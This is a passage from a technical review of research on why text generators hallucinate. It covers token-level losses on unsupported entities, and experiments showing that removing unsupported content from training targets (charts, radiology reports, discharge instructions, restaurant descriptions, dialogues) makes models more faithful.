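The pattern extends beyond headlines. Cha and Lee (2024), in *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts*, tested 24 language models on six datasets of dialogue responses, summaries and biographies that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The two groups differed significantly in 88% to 98% of the combinations, depending on the type of model and the measure, usually because the models gave unfaithful texts lower probability. Larger models were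 not consistently better at separating the groups. When Cha and Lee fine-tuned GPT-2 on two of the dialogue datasets, the difference in probability grew, as one would expect if training improves the prediction of supported words more than unsupported ones.

But low confidence has causes besides hidden knowledge. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) ranked the outputs of a model trained on ToTTo, a dataset of sentences about Wikipedia tables, by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token. Of the most uncertain 5% of outputs, 41.3% were faithful to the table, compared with 78.9% of the middle 5% and 99.0% of the least uncertain 5%. Hidden knowledge is unlikely to explain much of this uncertainty, because ToTTo's annotators had revised the target sentences to fit the tables.

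Xiao and Wang also trained several copies of the same model to see where its uncertainty came from. Uncertainty comes from the data when all the copies spread their probability over the same words, and from the models, which have not learned enough, when each copy is sure of a different word. The uncertainty about the missing weekday comes entirely from the data, because every well-trained copy would give each day a probability of 0.2. In image captioning, however, hallucination correlated more strongly with uncertainty from the models (0.27 to 0.36 across four systems) than with uncertainty from the data (0.13 to 0.30). Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that these systems often named the wrong object because they failed to recognize what was in the picture, not because annotators' captions had trained them to guess.

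### Losses on names, dates and numbers

The total loss for a target can hide a single unsupported word, so Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, looked at the loss on individual entities, meaning names, dates, numbers and, in medical texts, certain conditions. They counted an entity as unsupported if it did not appear in the input. They used XSum, the CNN/DailyMail collection of news articles with highlights, and three collections of simplified text: Cochrane (plain summaries of medical reviews), MedEasi (medical sentences) and ASSET (general sentences).

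The first column of the table below gives the number of targets, out of 100 from each test set, in which they found an unsupported entity. The other columns give the average loss per token on the entities in such targets, before and after one pass of fine-tuning on the dataset.

| Dataset | Targets with an unsupported entity | Unsupported, before | Supported, before | Unsupported, after | Supported, after |
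|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 68 | 2.445 | 0.601 | 1.592 | 0.331 |
| MedEasi | 80 | 2.231 | 0.772 | 2.070 | 0.443 |
| ASSET | 14 | 2.550 | 0.664 | 3.392 | 0.300 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74 | 2.910 | 2.083 | 1.842 | 1.447 |
| XSum | 83 | 1.865 | 1.934 | 0.946 | 1.354 |

In four of the five datasets, unsupported entities have higher loss than supported ones both before and after fine-tuning. The difference is largest on ASSET, where the final losses correspond to a confidence of about 3% for unsupported entities and 74% for supported ones.

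Fine-tuning lowered the loss on supported entities in all five datasets, as expected. It also lowered the loss on unsupported entities in the four datasets where most targets contain them, but raised it on ASSET, where only 14% of targets do. This is consistent with the model learning how often annotators add information and adjusting the probability it gives to unsupported entities to match. However, five datasets are few, and they differ in many other ways.

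For whole targets, the differences almost disappear. After fine-tuning, XSum targets with unsupported entities had an average loss of 0.049, compared with 0.043 for the others. Flores and Cohan explain that most tokens are not entities, so ordinary words dominate the average. Their figures for ordinary words are strange, however. A loss of 0.05 implies a confidence of about 95%, which is hard to believe for freely worded news summaries. Before fine-tuning, the loss on ordinary words in XSum was 19, whereas guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give only 10.8. Perhaps the averages include the filler tokens that programs add to make texts the same length. The figures for entities don't have this problem.

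### The reversal on XSum

XSum is an exception to the pattern. After fine-tuning, its unsupported entities had a loss of 0.946 and its supported ones 1.354, so the model was more confident about names and dates that were missing from the article than about those that were in it. Entities in XSum targets without any unsupported entity had an even higher loss, 1.776. The difference between 0.946 and 1.354 is the only one of the five that Flores and Cohan do not mark as statistically significant after fine-tuning, but their test was one-sided and may have been unable to detect a difference in the unexpected direction.

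A possible reason is their choice of starting point. They began with a version of BART, a text generator, that had already been trained on XSum. They then fine-tuned it on each dataset, including XSum again, and compared losses on the training examples. The model could therefore have already memorized some of the unsupported names in the XSum pairs. A slight reversal was present before this fine-tuning (1.865 against 1.934), and it grew as the model trained on XSum again.

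Cao and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared two models that fill in missing entities in summaries, one trained on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail. Many entities that were true but absent from the article had a high probability under the XSum model and a very low one under the CNN/DailyMail model. Where the gap was large, the entity appeared on average 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training documents and 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail ones. Where the XSum model had no advantage, the counts were much closer, at 2.85 and 2.46. Much of what a summarizer trained on XSum adds therefore seems to come from the training set.

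On XSum texts outside the training set, models are again less certain at unsupported words, at least as measured by entropy. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) used 500 reference summaries from the test set in which people had marked the unsupported passages. With BART fine-tuned on XSum, entropy averaged 3.115 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.390 at supported tokens. For a smaller model trained only on XSum, the averages were 4.197 and 3.689. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Flores and Cohan, because entropy depends on the whole spread of probabilities rather than on the annotator's actual word. The supported tokens also include many easy words such as "the" and "of".

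Prior training on XSum may not be the whole explanation. Memory should help with supported names as well as unsupported ones, so something else must give the unsupported ones an advantage. They may be easier to guess, because an article mentions many people and places that the model has to choose among, whereas an absent first name or country may have only one plausible value. Counting any entity missing from the article as unsupported would also include some that are only spelled differently. Cha and Lee found only a vague separation between faithful and unfaithful summaries of XSum articles, even though they tested general pretrained models on machine-written summaries. They suggest the length of the articles may be responsible. Repeating the measurement on held-out targets with a version of BART never trained on XSum would help settle the question.

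### Unsupported words with low loss

A word can lack support and still be easy to predict if it is part of a stock phrase. Flores and Cohan noticed that some Cochrane summaries state that the evidence is current to a certain date, even though the input gives no date. The phrase is so regular that a model can learn it almost word for word, but the date varies from one summary to the next. For the same review, about a trial with 34 women, one system dated the evidence to February 2019 and another to September 2016. A third gave May 2017 at the start of its summary and March 2017 later on. The models had learned to write the sentence but had no access to the date, which makes this a real counterpart to the invented headlines.

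The later parts of an unsupported addition often have low loss because the first part makes them predictable. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an XSum summary that calls the rugby player Jack Lam a "flanker" with a "two-year contract". The model has high loss on "flank", which the article doesn't support, but low loss on "er", since little else can follow. Similarly, the loss is high on "two" but not on "year".

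Snel and Oh observed this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), using outputs from four language models in the Llama 2 and Mistral families in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. They tested how well simple measures of uncertainty separate hallucinated tokens from other tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measures reached almost 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but were only slightly better than chance for later tokens. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens gave little sign of being hallucinated. Even at the first token, the strength of the signal varied greatly from one response to another.

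Models can also be confident about an unsupported fact because they have already learned it. For the article on Zac Goldsmith, which omits the year of the London election, Maynez and colleagues report that a pretrained language model correctly supplied 2016 after fine-tuning on XSum. In terms of the equation, Goldsmith's name in the input largely determines the year, so an ideal model would have little loss on it. An actual model has low loss only if it has learned the connection, and its loss would be higher on a summary about an obscure local election.

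High confidence in a detail may be better evidence that it is true than that the input supports it. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in summaries that BART had written for XSum articles. About 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. In one true addition, BART expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The false additions mostly had low probability, while the true additions and the supported entities tended to have high probability.

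They then built a classifier that used an entity's probability given the article, its probability without the article, and whether it appeared in the article. Removing the first feature lowered the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 81.8 to 70.3 for telling true entities from false ones. For telling supported entities from unsupported ones, the score fell only from 91.9 to 91.1, and whether the entity appeared in the article mattered far more.

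### Supported words with high loss

Words that the input supports can also have high loss. This loss comes from *H(Y|X,K)*, the uncertainty that remains even when the model has all the facts. An annotator may express something from the input in words that few others would choose. Goyal and colleagues give the example of an article about Dida, Milan's goalkeeper, who had partially won an appeal against a two-match ban. The annotator described him as "partially successful against" the ban. The article supports this, but a model that favors copied phrases gives the wording a low probability, and "partially", "successful" and "against" still had high loss after 7,000 training steps. The loss on "goalkeeper", which the annotator had copied, was low by then.

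These words are worth learning if summaries should use fresh language. Loss alone does not distinguish them from an unsupported date, so methods such as loss truncation, which discard the highest-loss parts of the data, can discard both.

### What the model learns first

Goyal and colleagues also followed the process over time. They fine-tuned BART and a second summarizer, PEGASUS, on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a set of radio interviews. At ten points during training, they had each model summarize 800 articles and recorded the probabilities it gave to the words of the reference summaries.

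At the start of fine-tuning, the summaries copied long stretches of the article, probably because the models had learned to copy during pretraining. On CNN/DailyMail and the interviews, where many references reuse the wording of the source, the models never reworded as much as the annotators who wrote the references. On XSum, BART reworded as much as the annotators after only 10% of the training, and PEGASUS did after about 30%.

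On XSum, Goyal and colleagues found that factual errors gradually increased during training, although they had expected errors to be most common at the beginning and then decline. After the first tenth of training, BART's score on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference summaries rose from 41.9 to 44.7, but the proportion of sentences with errors rose as well. The amount of rewording had levelled off by then, so it cannot easily explain the later errors. Goyal and colleagues attribute them to the model continuing to learn the peculiarities and unsupported details of the training summaries.

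The probabilities of individual words fit this account. One XSum summary describes a suspicious package at a Belfast office used by a member of parliament. The model's confidence in "package", which is in the article, became high early in training. Its confidence in "Party", which the annotator had added to the name of the Alliance, a political party in Northern Ireland, rose later and never reached the same level. This is a mild example, since many British readers would supply the word themselves, but Goyal and colleagues report that unsupported words generally had lower confidence than supported ones throughout training.

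This order makes sense if copying is easier to learn. In almost every training pair, some words from the article recur in the summary, and this pattern holds for new articles too. An added detail is not in the article, so the model must either find a pattern across many summaries or memorize the particular case, and both take longer. However, Goyal and colleagues measured errors with an automatic classifier and did not vary the training summaries while holding everything else fixed. Their curves show unsupported words becoming more probable as errors become more frequent, which is consistent with a causal link but does not establish one.

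## Experiments that add or remove unsupported content

A stronger test of whether unsupported content in training data makes models less faithful is to train the same model on two versions of a dataset, one with more unsupported content than the other, and compare the outputs. Researchers have done this for chart summaries, radiology reports, discharge instructions, restaurant descriptions and conversations. In every case, at least one model was more faithful when trained on the version with less unsupported content, although several of the experiments also changed something else.

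### Chart summaries

The most direct test is to add unsupported sentences to clean data. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 10,593 chart-summary pairs from AutoChart, a handcrafted dataset whose summaries contain nothing beyond the chart. They prompted GPT-2, a small language model, with a randomly chosen sentence from each summary and inserted the sentence it generated at a random point in that summary. They then fine-tuned one copy of T5, a pretrained text generator, on the original summaries and another on the altered ones, and read 50 outputs from each. They found no hallucinations in the outputs of the copy trained on the original summaries and 27 in those of the other copy, all of which added information rather than contradicting the chart.

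The charts, the model and the training settings were the same, so the inserted sentences almost certainly caused the difference. But they were a crude substitute for what an annotator would add from background knowledge. GPT-2 had no information about the charts, and it always chose the most likely token, which tends to make its text repetitive. The second copy of T5 wrote a repetitive summary in 43 of the 50 cases, so it had probably learned both to add such sentences and to copy their style.

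The same team also tested the effect of removing unsupported content, using 8,147 charts from the statistics website Statista. Of 50 human-written summaries sampled, 20 contained information that the chart did not support. The researchers wrote out each chart's data as text, used an entailment model to score every sentence of the summary against it, and deleted the sentences with low scores. When they fine-tuned T5 on the uncut summaries, 18 of 50 outputs contained unsupported information. After fine-tuning on the filtered summaries, 4 of the 50 outputs for the same charts did. For a chart about road rage, the output of the model trained on uncut summaries included the claim that every survey participant held a valid US driving licence, which the chart did not mention, while the output of the model trained on filtered summaries gave only the percentages.

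The researchers made that count themselves. They also recruited 25 British participants to judge 50 summaries from each version, with five participants judging each summary. The participants found outside information in 38% of summaries from the first version and 17% from the second. They rated the second version slightly less informative, at 3.60 out of 5 compared with 3.80, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

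The filter handled only 69 of 100 summaries correctly, and it could delete sentences but not replace them. As a result, 28% of the new summaries were a single sentence long, which leaves little room for additions. That alone can't explain the improvement, because if 28% of the outputs had become clean and the rest had stayed the same, about 13 of the 50 would still have contained additions. But the other summaries may have become shorter too, and ul Islam and colleagues trained each version only once. However, on one automatic measure, the share of neutral statements, which may be additions, rose from 44.4% to 56.5%.

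### Earlier scans in radiology reports

In generated radiology reports, mentions of earlier scans that the model never saw are easy to recognize as unsupported. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* presents RadTex, a model trained on the chest X-rays and reports in MIMIC-CXR. RadTex mentioned an earlier examination in 43.0% of the reports it generated. Its developers then deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or the letters "compar" and retrained the model from scratch. Mentions of earlier examinations fell by 99.8%, which implies that fewer than one report in a thousand still contained one. The model's F1 score for clinical findings, which compares its reports with those of radiologists, fell by 4.0%. A likely reason is that many of the deleted sentences also described the current image.

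No person judged these outputs. The same text search selected the sentences for deletion and counted the mentions afterwards, so both times it missed comparisons phrased in other words. A sample report from the final model describes the contours of the central chest as "stable in appearance" and some fluid as "residual", and both words imply an earlier image. The 99.8% figure therefore applies only to the deleted expressions.

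Rewriting the sentences would preserve more of their content, but it is hard to remove every unsupported claim this way. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024), GPT-4 removed over half, but not all, of the references to earlier exams from a set of reports.

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* takes the opposite approach, leaving the reports as they are and giving the model more of what the radiologist knew. Its researchers fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a medical model that accepts images and text, in two ways. One version learned to write reports from single images. The other learned from the same reports but also received earlier studies and other clinical context, where these were available. Both versions then wrote reports for new patients without any of this context. A program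 counted the reports that contained at least one of 33 expressions of time or change:

| Part of the report | Number of reports | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 2,668 | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Conclusions | 3,955 | 43.8% | 25.8% |

This is valuable evidence because both versions were trained to write the same texts. "New from prior exam" was equally common in both versions' training, but the second version's input often included a prior exam when the phrase appeared. The second version could therefore lower its loss by linking the phrase to an earlier study, whereas the first could only make the phrase more probable in general. When tested without context, the two were about equally accurate on clinical findings, so the second version did not avoid comparisons by writing worse reports.

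The counts are rough, however, because the list includes words such as "increased" and "developing", which can describe a single image, so some of the flagged reports may make no comparison with an earlier one. The prompts also included an instruction to compare only when earlier studies were available, so the model may have learned to compare only when instructed. Even so, a quarter of the conclusions contained one of the listed expressions. Some training reports probably still referred to scans the model never received, since it took at most the two most recent earlier studies and the archives may lack others that the radiologist had seen.

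### Discharge instructions

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) removed unsupported content by hand from discharge instructions, in which doctors explain to patients what happened in hospital and what to do next. The model's input was only the "Brief Hospital Course" section of the medical record, but the doctors knew much more. Two sixth-year medical students, both members of the research team, marked 286 hallucinations in 100 of these texts. The researchers then made a cleaned copy of each text by deleting or replacing the marked passages.

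The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open language model, on either the 100 original texts or the 100 cleaned ones. They used GPT-4 without fine-tuning, with five original examples, five cleaned examples or no examples in its prompt. Each version generated instructions for the same 20 patients, and the students marked the results in shuffled order so that they would not know which model had produced each text.

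| Model | Examples | Hallucinations per text | Missing key facts per text | Words per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4 | 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

The number of words and key facts hardly changed, so neither model became more faithful by writing less. For Llama 2, the largest reduction was in unsupported medical conditions, which fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 texts. In one example, the version trained on original texts told a patient to increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose the record did not support. The version trained on cleaned texts gave no dose, though both versions wrongly told the patient to continue antibiotics at home.

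The study had only twenty patients, and the number of hallucinations varied so much from text to text that the difference for Llama 2 is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of texts are treated as independent. Comparing the two texts for each patient might give a clearer result, but the published averages are not enough to do this. The students also found the task hard. Working separately, they agreed on only 59% of the passages they marked in the generated texts, and they settled the rest by discussion.

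The evidence for GPT-4 is even weaker, as the three rows of the table correspond to totals of 14, 8 and 9 hallucinations. If the pattern is real, the original examples made GPT-4 less faithful than it was with no examples, and cleaning them only removed that effect. GPT-4's parameters did not change, so the cause would be imitation of the examples in the prompt rather than training on them.

### Restaurant descriptions with corrected inputs

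For the E2E dataset, crowd workers wrote descriptions of restaurants from short lists of attributes, such as the name, the type of food and the price range. They often left out an attribute, changed one or added one that wasn't on the list. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, used a program to correct each list to match its description. They changed the input rather than the text, as the radiology researchers did when they supplied earlier scans.

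They measured errors as the number of added, missing and wrong attributes in the output, divided by the number of attributes in the input. For TGen, a neural generator, corrected training data reduced this rate from 15.94% to 0.97%, averaged over five training runs. When TGen also had a component that picks the candidate output closest to the input, the corrected data reduced the rate from 4.27% to 0.12%. The researchers also checked 100 outputs by hand for each training set, and found 22 missing attributes and no added ones with the original data, and neither kind of error with the corrected data.

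So the headline figure of 97% is mostly about omissions, which do not come from an annotator's extra knowledge. But Dušek and colleagues also corrected the two kinds of mismatch separately. These are the results for TGen without the extra component, on test data with corrected inputs:

| Mismatches corrected in the training data | Added attributes in outputs | Missing attributes in outputs |
|---|---|---|
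| None | 0.34% | 9.81% |
| Additions only | 0.02% | 11.58% |
| Omissions only | 0.43% | 2.84% |
| Both | 0.17% | 1.31% |

Dušek and colleagues emphasize that correcting omissions reduced total errors far more than correcting additions did. For the question of cause, it matters more that each correction reduced its own kind of error. Additions nearly disappeared when the researchers corrected additions, and did not fall at all when they corrected only omissions. The pattern was the same with the extra component, where additions fell from 0.40% to 0.05% when the researchers corrected additions, but only to 0.37% when they corrected only omissions. A general improvement in data quality should have reduced both kinds of error. The pattern is clear, but the effect is small because additions were very rare from the start.

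Correcting both additions and omissions left more additions than correcting additions alone, perhaps because a model that has learned to leave things out also adds less. The correction program also missed many additions. Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, found 4,475 still uncorrected in the cleaned training set, compared with 10,028 in the original. Of the 10,931 omissions they counted in the original, only 23 remained.

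### Edited conversations

In the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, one of the two speakers, the wizard, sees a passage from Wikipedia and is supposed to use it. For *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues had crowd workers edit the wizard's replies so that they contained only what the passage supported. The workers changed 84.7% of the replies. In one conversation, the other speaker wants to learn to surf but is afraid of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally says it loves surfing, but in the edited reply it explains that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, then describes how a surfer rides a wave. When three new workers checked 500 edited replies, they found hallucinations in 5.6%.

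The researchers then fine-tuned T5 on each version. Three raters, who agreed closely, judged 200 responses from each model. When tested on edited conversations, the model trained on the original conversations hallucinated in 55.8% of responses, and the model trained on the edited ones in 23.2%. The improvement did not come from more data, since the edited training set was only about a third of the size. The rate also fell when the models were tested on the original conversations, from 48.0% to 24.2%. The model trained on edited conversations also hallucinated less on two other datasets than models trained on those datasets. The rates were 41.0% against 71.4% on TopicalChat, and 48.4% against 68.4% on CMU-DoG.

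An automatic classifier showed a much larger reduction on the edited test conversations, from 46.5% to 4.3%. But the researchers had trained it to separate unsupported original replies from both supported originals and edited replies, so its scores may partly reflect the style of the editing.

Besides removing unsupported content, the workers rewrote vague and unhelpful replies, avoided copying from the passage and gave the wizard the character of a bot. The last change could have had a large effect, because about half of the hallucinations in the original data are personal disclosures, which a bot has no reason to make. One model trained on the original conversations claimed to be a nurse when asked about being a paramedic, while a model trained on the edited ones replied that it was a bot. The result is good evidence that training on better replies makes a model more faithful, but it does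 not show how much of the improvement came from removing unsupported facts.

T5 trained on the original conversations and then on the edited ones hallucinated in 20.9% of responses, slightly less than T5 trained on the edited conversations alone. The raters therefore detected no lasting harm from the earlier training on unsupported replies.

### More hallucination than in the training data

In their earlier audit of dialogue datasets, Dziri and colleagues also compared models with their training data. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset: GPT-2; DoHA, which processes the text on the screen separately from the conversation; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control codes that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The two linguists who had judged the training responses then judged 200 responses from each model. The table gives the percentage that were wholly or partly unsupported.

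| Dataset | Training responses | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 produced responses with unsupported content more often than they appeared in its training data, by 15 to 19 percentage points, which is too large a gap to be explained by sampling error. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0% of its responses were entirely unsupported, compared with 19.7% in the data. DoHA's rate of unsupported content was clearly higher than its training data's only on TopicalChat. CTRL's rate was not clearly higher on any dataset, and on Wizard of Wikipedia it was much lower. But 42.0% of CTRL's responses there were supported by the passage and did not fit the conversation, mostly because it copied long stretches of the passage.

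The training responses and the models' responses come from different conversations, so differences in topic may explain some of the gap. Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes but tested none of them: the model's reliance on its own earlier words, a loss function that penalizes the model for giving any target very low probability, random sampling, and patterns learned in pretraining on internet text.

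Decoding could also amplify hallucination, as greedy decoding did with the weekdays in headlines. Dziri and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 60% of the probability. This also favours whatever is most common in the training data, and in each of the three datasets, most responses contained something unsupported.

That explanation does not work for the edited conversations, where 5.6% of the training replies contained hallucinations but 23.2% of T5's responses did. Different people judged the two samples, which may explain part of the gap, but a fourfold difference probably also has other causes, such as errors in how T5 processed the passage or its use of information from pretraining.

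Models do not always amplify the unsupported content in their training texts. Llama 2, trained on the doctors' original texts, produced 2.60 hallucinations per text, slightly fewer than the 2.86 in those texts. In the AutoChart experiment, an unsupported sentence seems to have been added to each altered summary, but the 50 outputs contained only 27 such sentences.

### Model design, decoding, input format and length

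In most of these comparisons, both versions of the model had the same design and decoding method, so these factors cannot explain why one version hallucinated less. They can still affect how much hallucination remains and how much cleaning helps. On the restaurant data, Dušek and colleagues also tried SC-LSTM, a generator with a different way of tracking which attributes it has mentioned. Corrected training data reduced its error rate only from 31.51% to 29.37%, and its additions rose from 2.79% to 3.85%. For TGen, by contrast, corrected data helped more than the component that chose among candidate outputs, which on its own reduced errors from 15.94% to 4.27%.

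The format of the input matters mainly for contradictions. An earlier chart summarizer, which did not receive the chart's title, contradicted the data in 22 of 50 outputs and added information in 13. ul Islam and colleagues included the title and placed each value next to its label. T5 trained on this format produced no contradictions in 50 outputs, but 18 still contained additions, which became rarer only after the filtering. The earlier summarizer was also a weaker model, so the difference may not be due to the format alone. The results still fit the view that contradictions and additions have different causes.

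When cleaning shortens the training targets, their length is the most serious rival explanation for any improvement. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with LLaVA-7B, a model that describes images. The researchers quizzed the model repeatedly about details in long human-written captions and removed any detail it got wrong in more than 20% of its answers, then fine-tuned it on the edited captions. The share of claims in the model's own captions that contradicted the reference fell from 47.2% to 33.7%, but those captions also shrank from 109 words to 55. When the researchers removed details at random instead, the model's captions were again 55 words long, and 34.7% of their claims contradicted the reference. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from training on less detailed captions, regardless of which details were removed.

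Yanuka and colleagues see the remaining difference of one percentage point as evidence that details a model can't reliably perceive do harm, but that is a small difference on which to base the conclusion. Their experiment also differs from the problem of annotators' knowledge, since the people who wrote the captions could see these details in the picture, and the automatic measure ignored claims that the reference neither supported nor contradicted. Still, it shows why the chart experiment needs a version with randomly deleted sentences. Length is a poor explanation for the other results, because deleting sentences at random would not have removed nearly all mentions of "prior" from RadTex's reports, and the discharge instructions kept their length.

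Few of these experiments involve recent models. MedGemma-4B, from 2025, is the newest model for which researchers compared supported and unsupported versions of the same targets. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that large language models became more faithful after fine-tuning on hallucination-free summaries and on summaries in which GPT-4o had marked the unfaithful passages. But its methods also train the models to avoid the marked passages, so the improvement can't be attributed to clean targets alone. None of the experiments changed the training targets of a model as capable as today's best. The closest is the GPT-4 experiment, which tested examples in a prompt rather than training targets and covered 20 patients.

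## The cost in training data

Unsupported words may also waste training data. A word that the model has no way to predict keeps changing the model's parameters, but those changes don't help it with new inputs. This argument follows from the mathematics of the loss, but there is little direct evidence for it. The best test is a single comparison using a model trained on chest X-rays. Most other studies of data efficiency remove unsupported words along with many other kinds of material.

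### Updates that cancel out

A text generator first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. For each token in the target, the training program computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each score rose slightly, and adjusts the parameters to move the scores the opposite way. If the annotator's next token is *y*, the gradient for the score *z* of any token *v* is

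$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the annotator's token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Together, these values are called a one-hot target. The gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus this target.

The formula shows why the updates for the weekday headlines cancel out once the model gives each day a probability of 0.2. If the annotator wrote "Thursday", the gradient is −0.8 for Thursday and 0.2 for each of the other days, so no individual update is zero. But each day is the right answer in one headline out of five, so the average gradient for any day is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

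They are also large. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, give the squared length of the gradient as

$$\sum_v p_v^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

For the weekday, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits is 0.8 every time. For a token that the model correctly predicts with 95% confidence, it is at most 0.005, so the weekday's gradient is at least 12 times as long. Further training doesn't shrink the weekday's gradient, because the model never gets better at predicting the day.

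The early updates contain a signal, but it is the annotators' habit of adding a day, which a faithful model should not learn. Once the model has learned the proportions, the remaining updates are only noise. If training goes through a small dataset several times, these updates can add up to memorization instead of cancelling out.

A training program averages the gradients from many examples to reduce noise, but halving the noise takes four times as many examples. For the weekday headlines, the choice between "on" and stopping adds noise with an average squared length of 0.48 per headline. The guess at the day occurs in 60% of headlines and adds another 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the articles stated the day, this second part would disappear. Because they don't, the program needs twice as many headlines for an equally precise average at this point in the text, assuming that both choices affect the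 parameters equally. The other words in a headline also add noise, so an equally precise average for the headline as a whole would take less than twice as many.

Supported words also add noise when annotators can express the same fact in several ways. The argument therefore applies to both supported and unsupported words, but the noise from unsupported words would disappear if the input contained what the annotator knew.

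### Almost half the loss

In the real data of the Gigaword audit, headlines that needed new facts accounted for roughly 47% of the total loss. They made up 35% of the headlines and had an average loss of 34.3, so they contributed 0.35 × 34.3 = 12.0 to the average loss per headline. The other 65% had an average loss of 20.5 and contributed 13.3. Kang and Hashimoto conclude that a model must devote substantial effort to learning to hallucinate to reach a low loss on this dataset.

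Only part of that 47% is due to the new facts, because the same headlines also contain ordinary words. If those headlines would otherwise have had the same average loss as the rest, the new facts account for 0.35 × 13.8 = 4.8, or 19% of the total.

A headline's share of the loss can also differ from its share of the gradient. The loss on a token has no upper limit, but the length of its gradient with respect to the scores cannot exceed about 1.4. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, more than four times that of the weekday, but its gradient is at most about 1.6 times as long. If the high loss of headlines with new facts comes from a few very improbable words, these headlines probably account for a smaller share of the gradient than of the loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not measure gradients, so the actual share is unknown.

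### Better image features from fewer sentences

The most direct evidence comes from RadTex, the model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Its image encoder turns an X-ray into numerical features, and another part writes the report from them. Training on reports was mainly meant to produce a good encoder. To test the encoder, the developers froze it and trained a simple classifier to detect nine findings from its features. They scored the classifier by AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for a classifier that always ranks patients with a finding above patients without it.

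According to *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, the encoder's AUC rose from 78.7 to 79.3 when the developers deleted the sentences in the training reports that referred to earlier scans. It improved even though it had less text to learn from. For comparison, doubling the training steps from 50,000 to 100,000 raised the AUC by 0.8.

This fits the argument about noise. An encoder can't find "unchanged from the prior exam" in a single image, so the gradient from those words does little to help it learn which features matter. But the difference is small. Each figure is an average of three trials with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the trials seem to have repeated only the training of the classifier, not of RadTex. Two full training runs on the same reports might differ by more than that. There was also no control with other sentences deleted at random.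 The deletion made the generated reports slightly less accurate.

*OpenVision 2* (2025) reports a similar benefit outside medicine. Image encoders trained to write captions improved significantly when machine-written captions replaced the text that websites attach to their images. But machine-written captions also differ from web text in style and detail, so the result is evidence about caption quality in general.

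### Small clean sets and large noisy ones

If unsupported words waste data, a small clean dataset should sometimes match a larger noisy one. *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020) came closest to testing this. It used Gigaword, where the input is only the first sentence of an article, and a Japanese dataset, where it is the first three.

Three people judged whether the text supported the headline in 1,000 pairs from Gigaword. The first sentence supported the headline in 70.3% of cases, and the full article did in 92.8%. Most of the facts missing from the first sentence were in the rest of the article, which was not in the model's input because the dataset's builders had removed it. Longer inputs would have fixed many of these pairs, but they would have required more computation, and the Japanese training set did not include the full articles.

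Matsumaru and colleagues instead trained entailment classifiers to find unsupported headlines and removed those pairs. In a third version of each dataset, they put the discarded inputs back with machine-generated headlines. They trained the same type of model on each version:

| Training data | Pairs | Outputs classified as entailed | Word overlap with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, full | 3.8 million | 85.8% | 35.80 |
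| English, filtered | 2.7 million | 91.5% | 35.24 |
| English, filtered plus generated headlines | 3.8 million | 93.6% | 35.85 |
| Japanese, full | 1.7 million | 90.3% | 48.08 |
| Japanese, filtered | 0.8 million | 95.7% | 46.08 |
| Japanese, filtered plus generated headlines | 1.7 million | 96.3% | 45.62 |

Trained on 29% fewer pairs, the English model was more faithful and lost only about half a point of overlap with the references. The Japanese model lost two points after filtering removed half its data. Matsumaru and colleagues attribute the losses to the smaller training sets. Another possible cause is that the references themselves contain unsupported words, so a model that stops generating such words also loses some chance matches.

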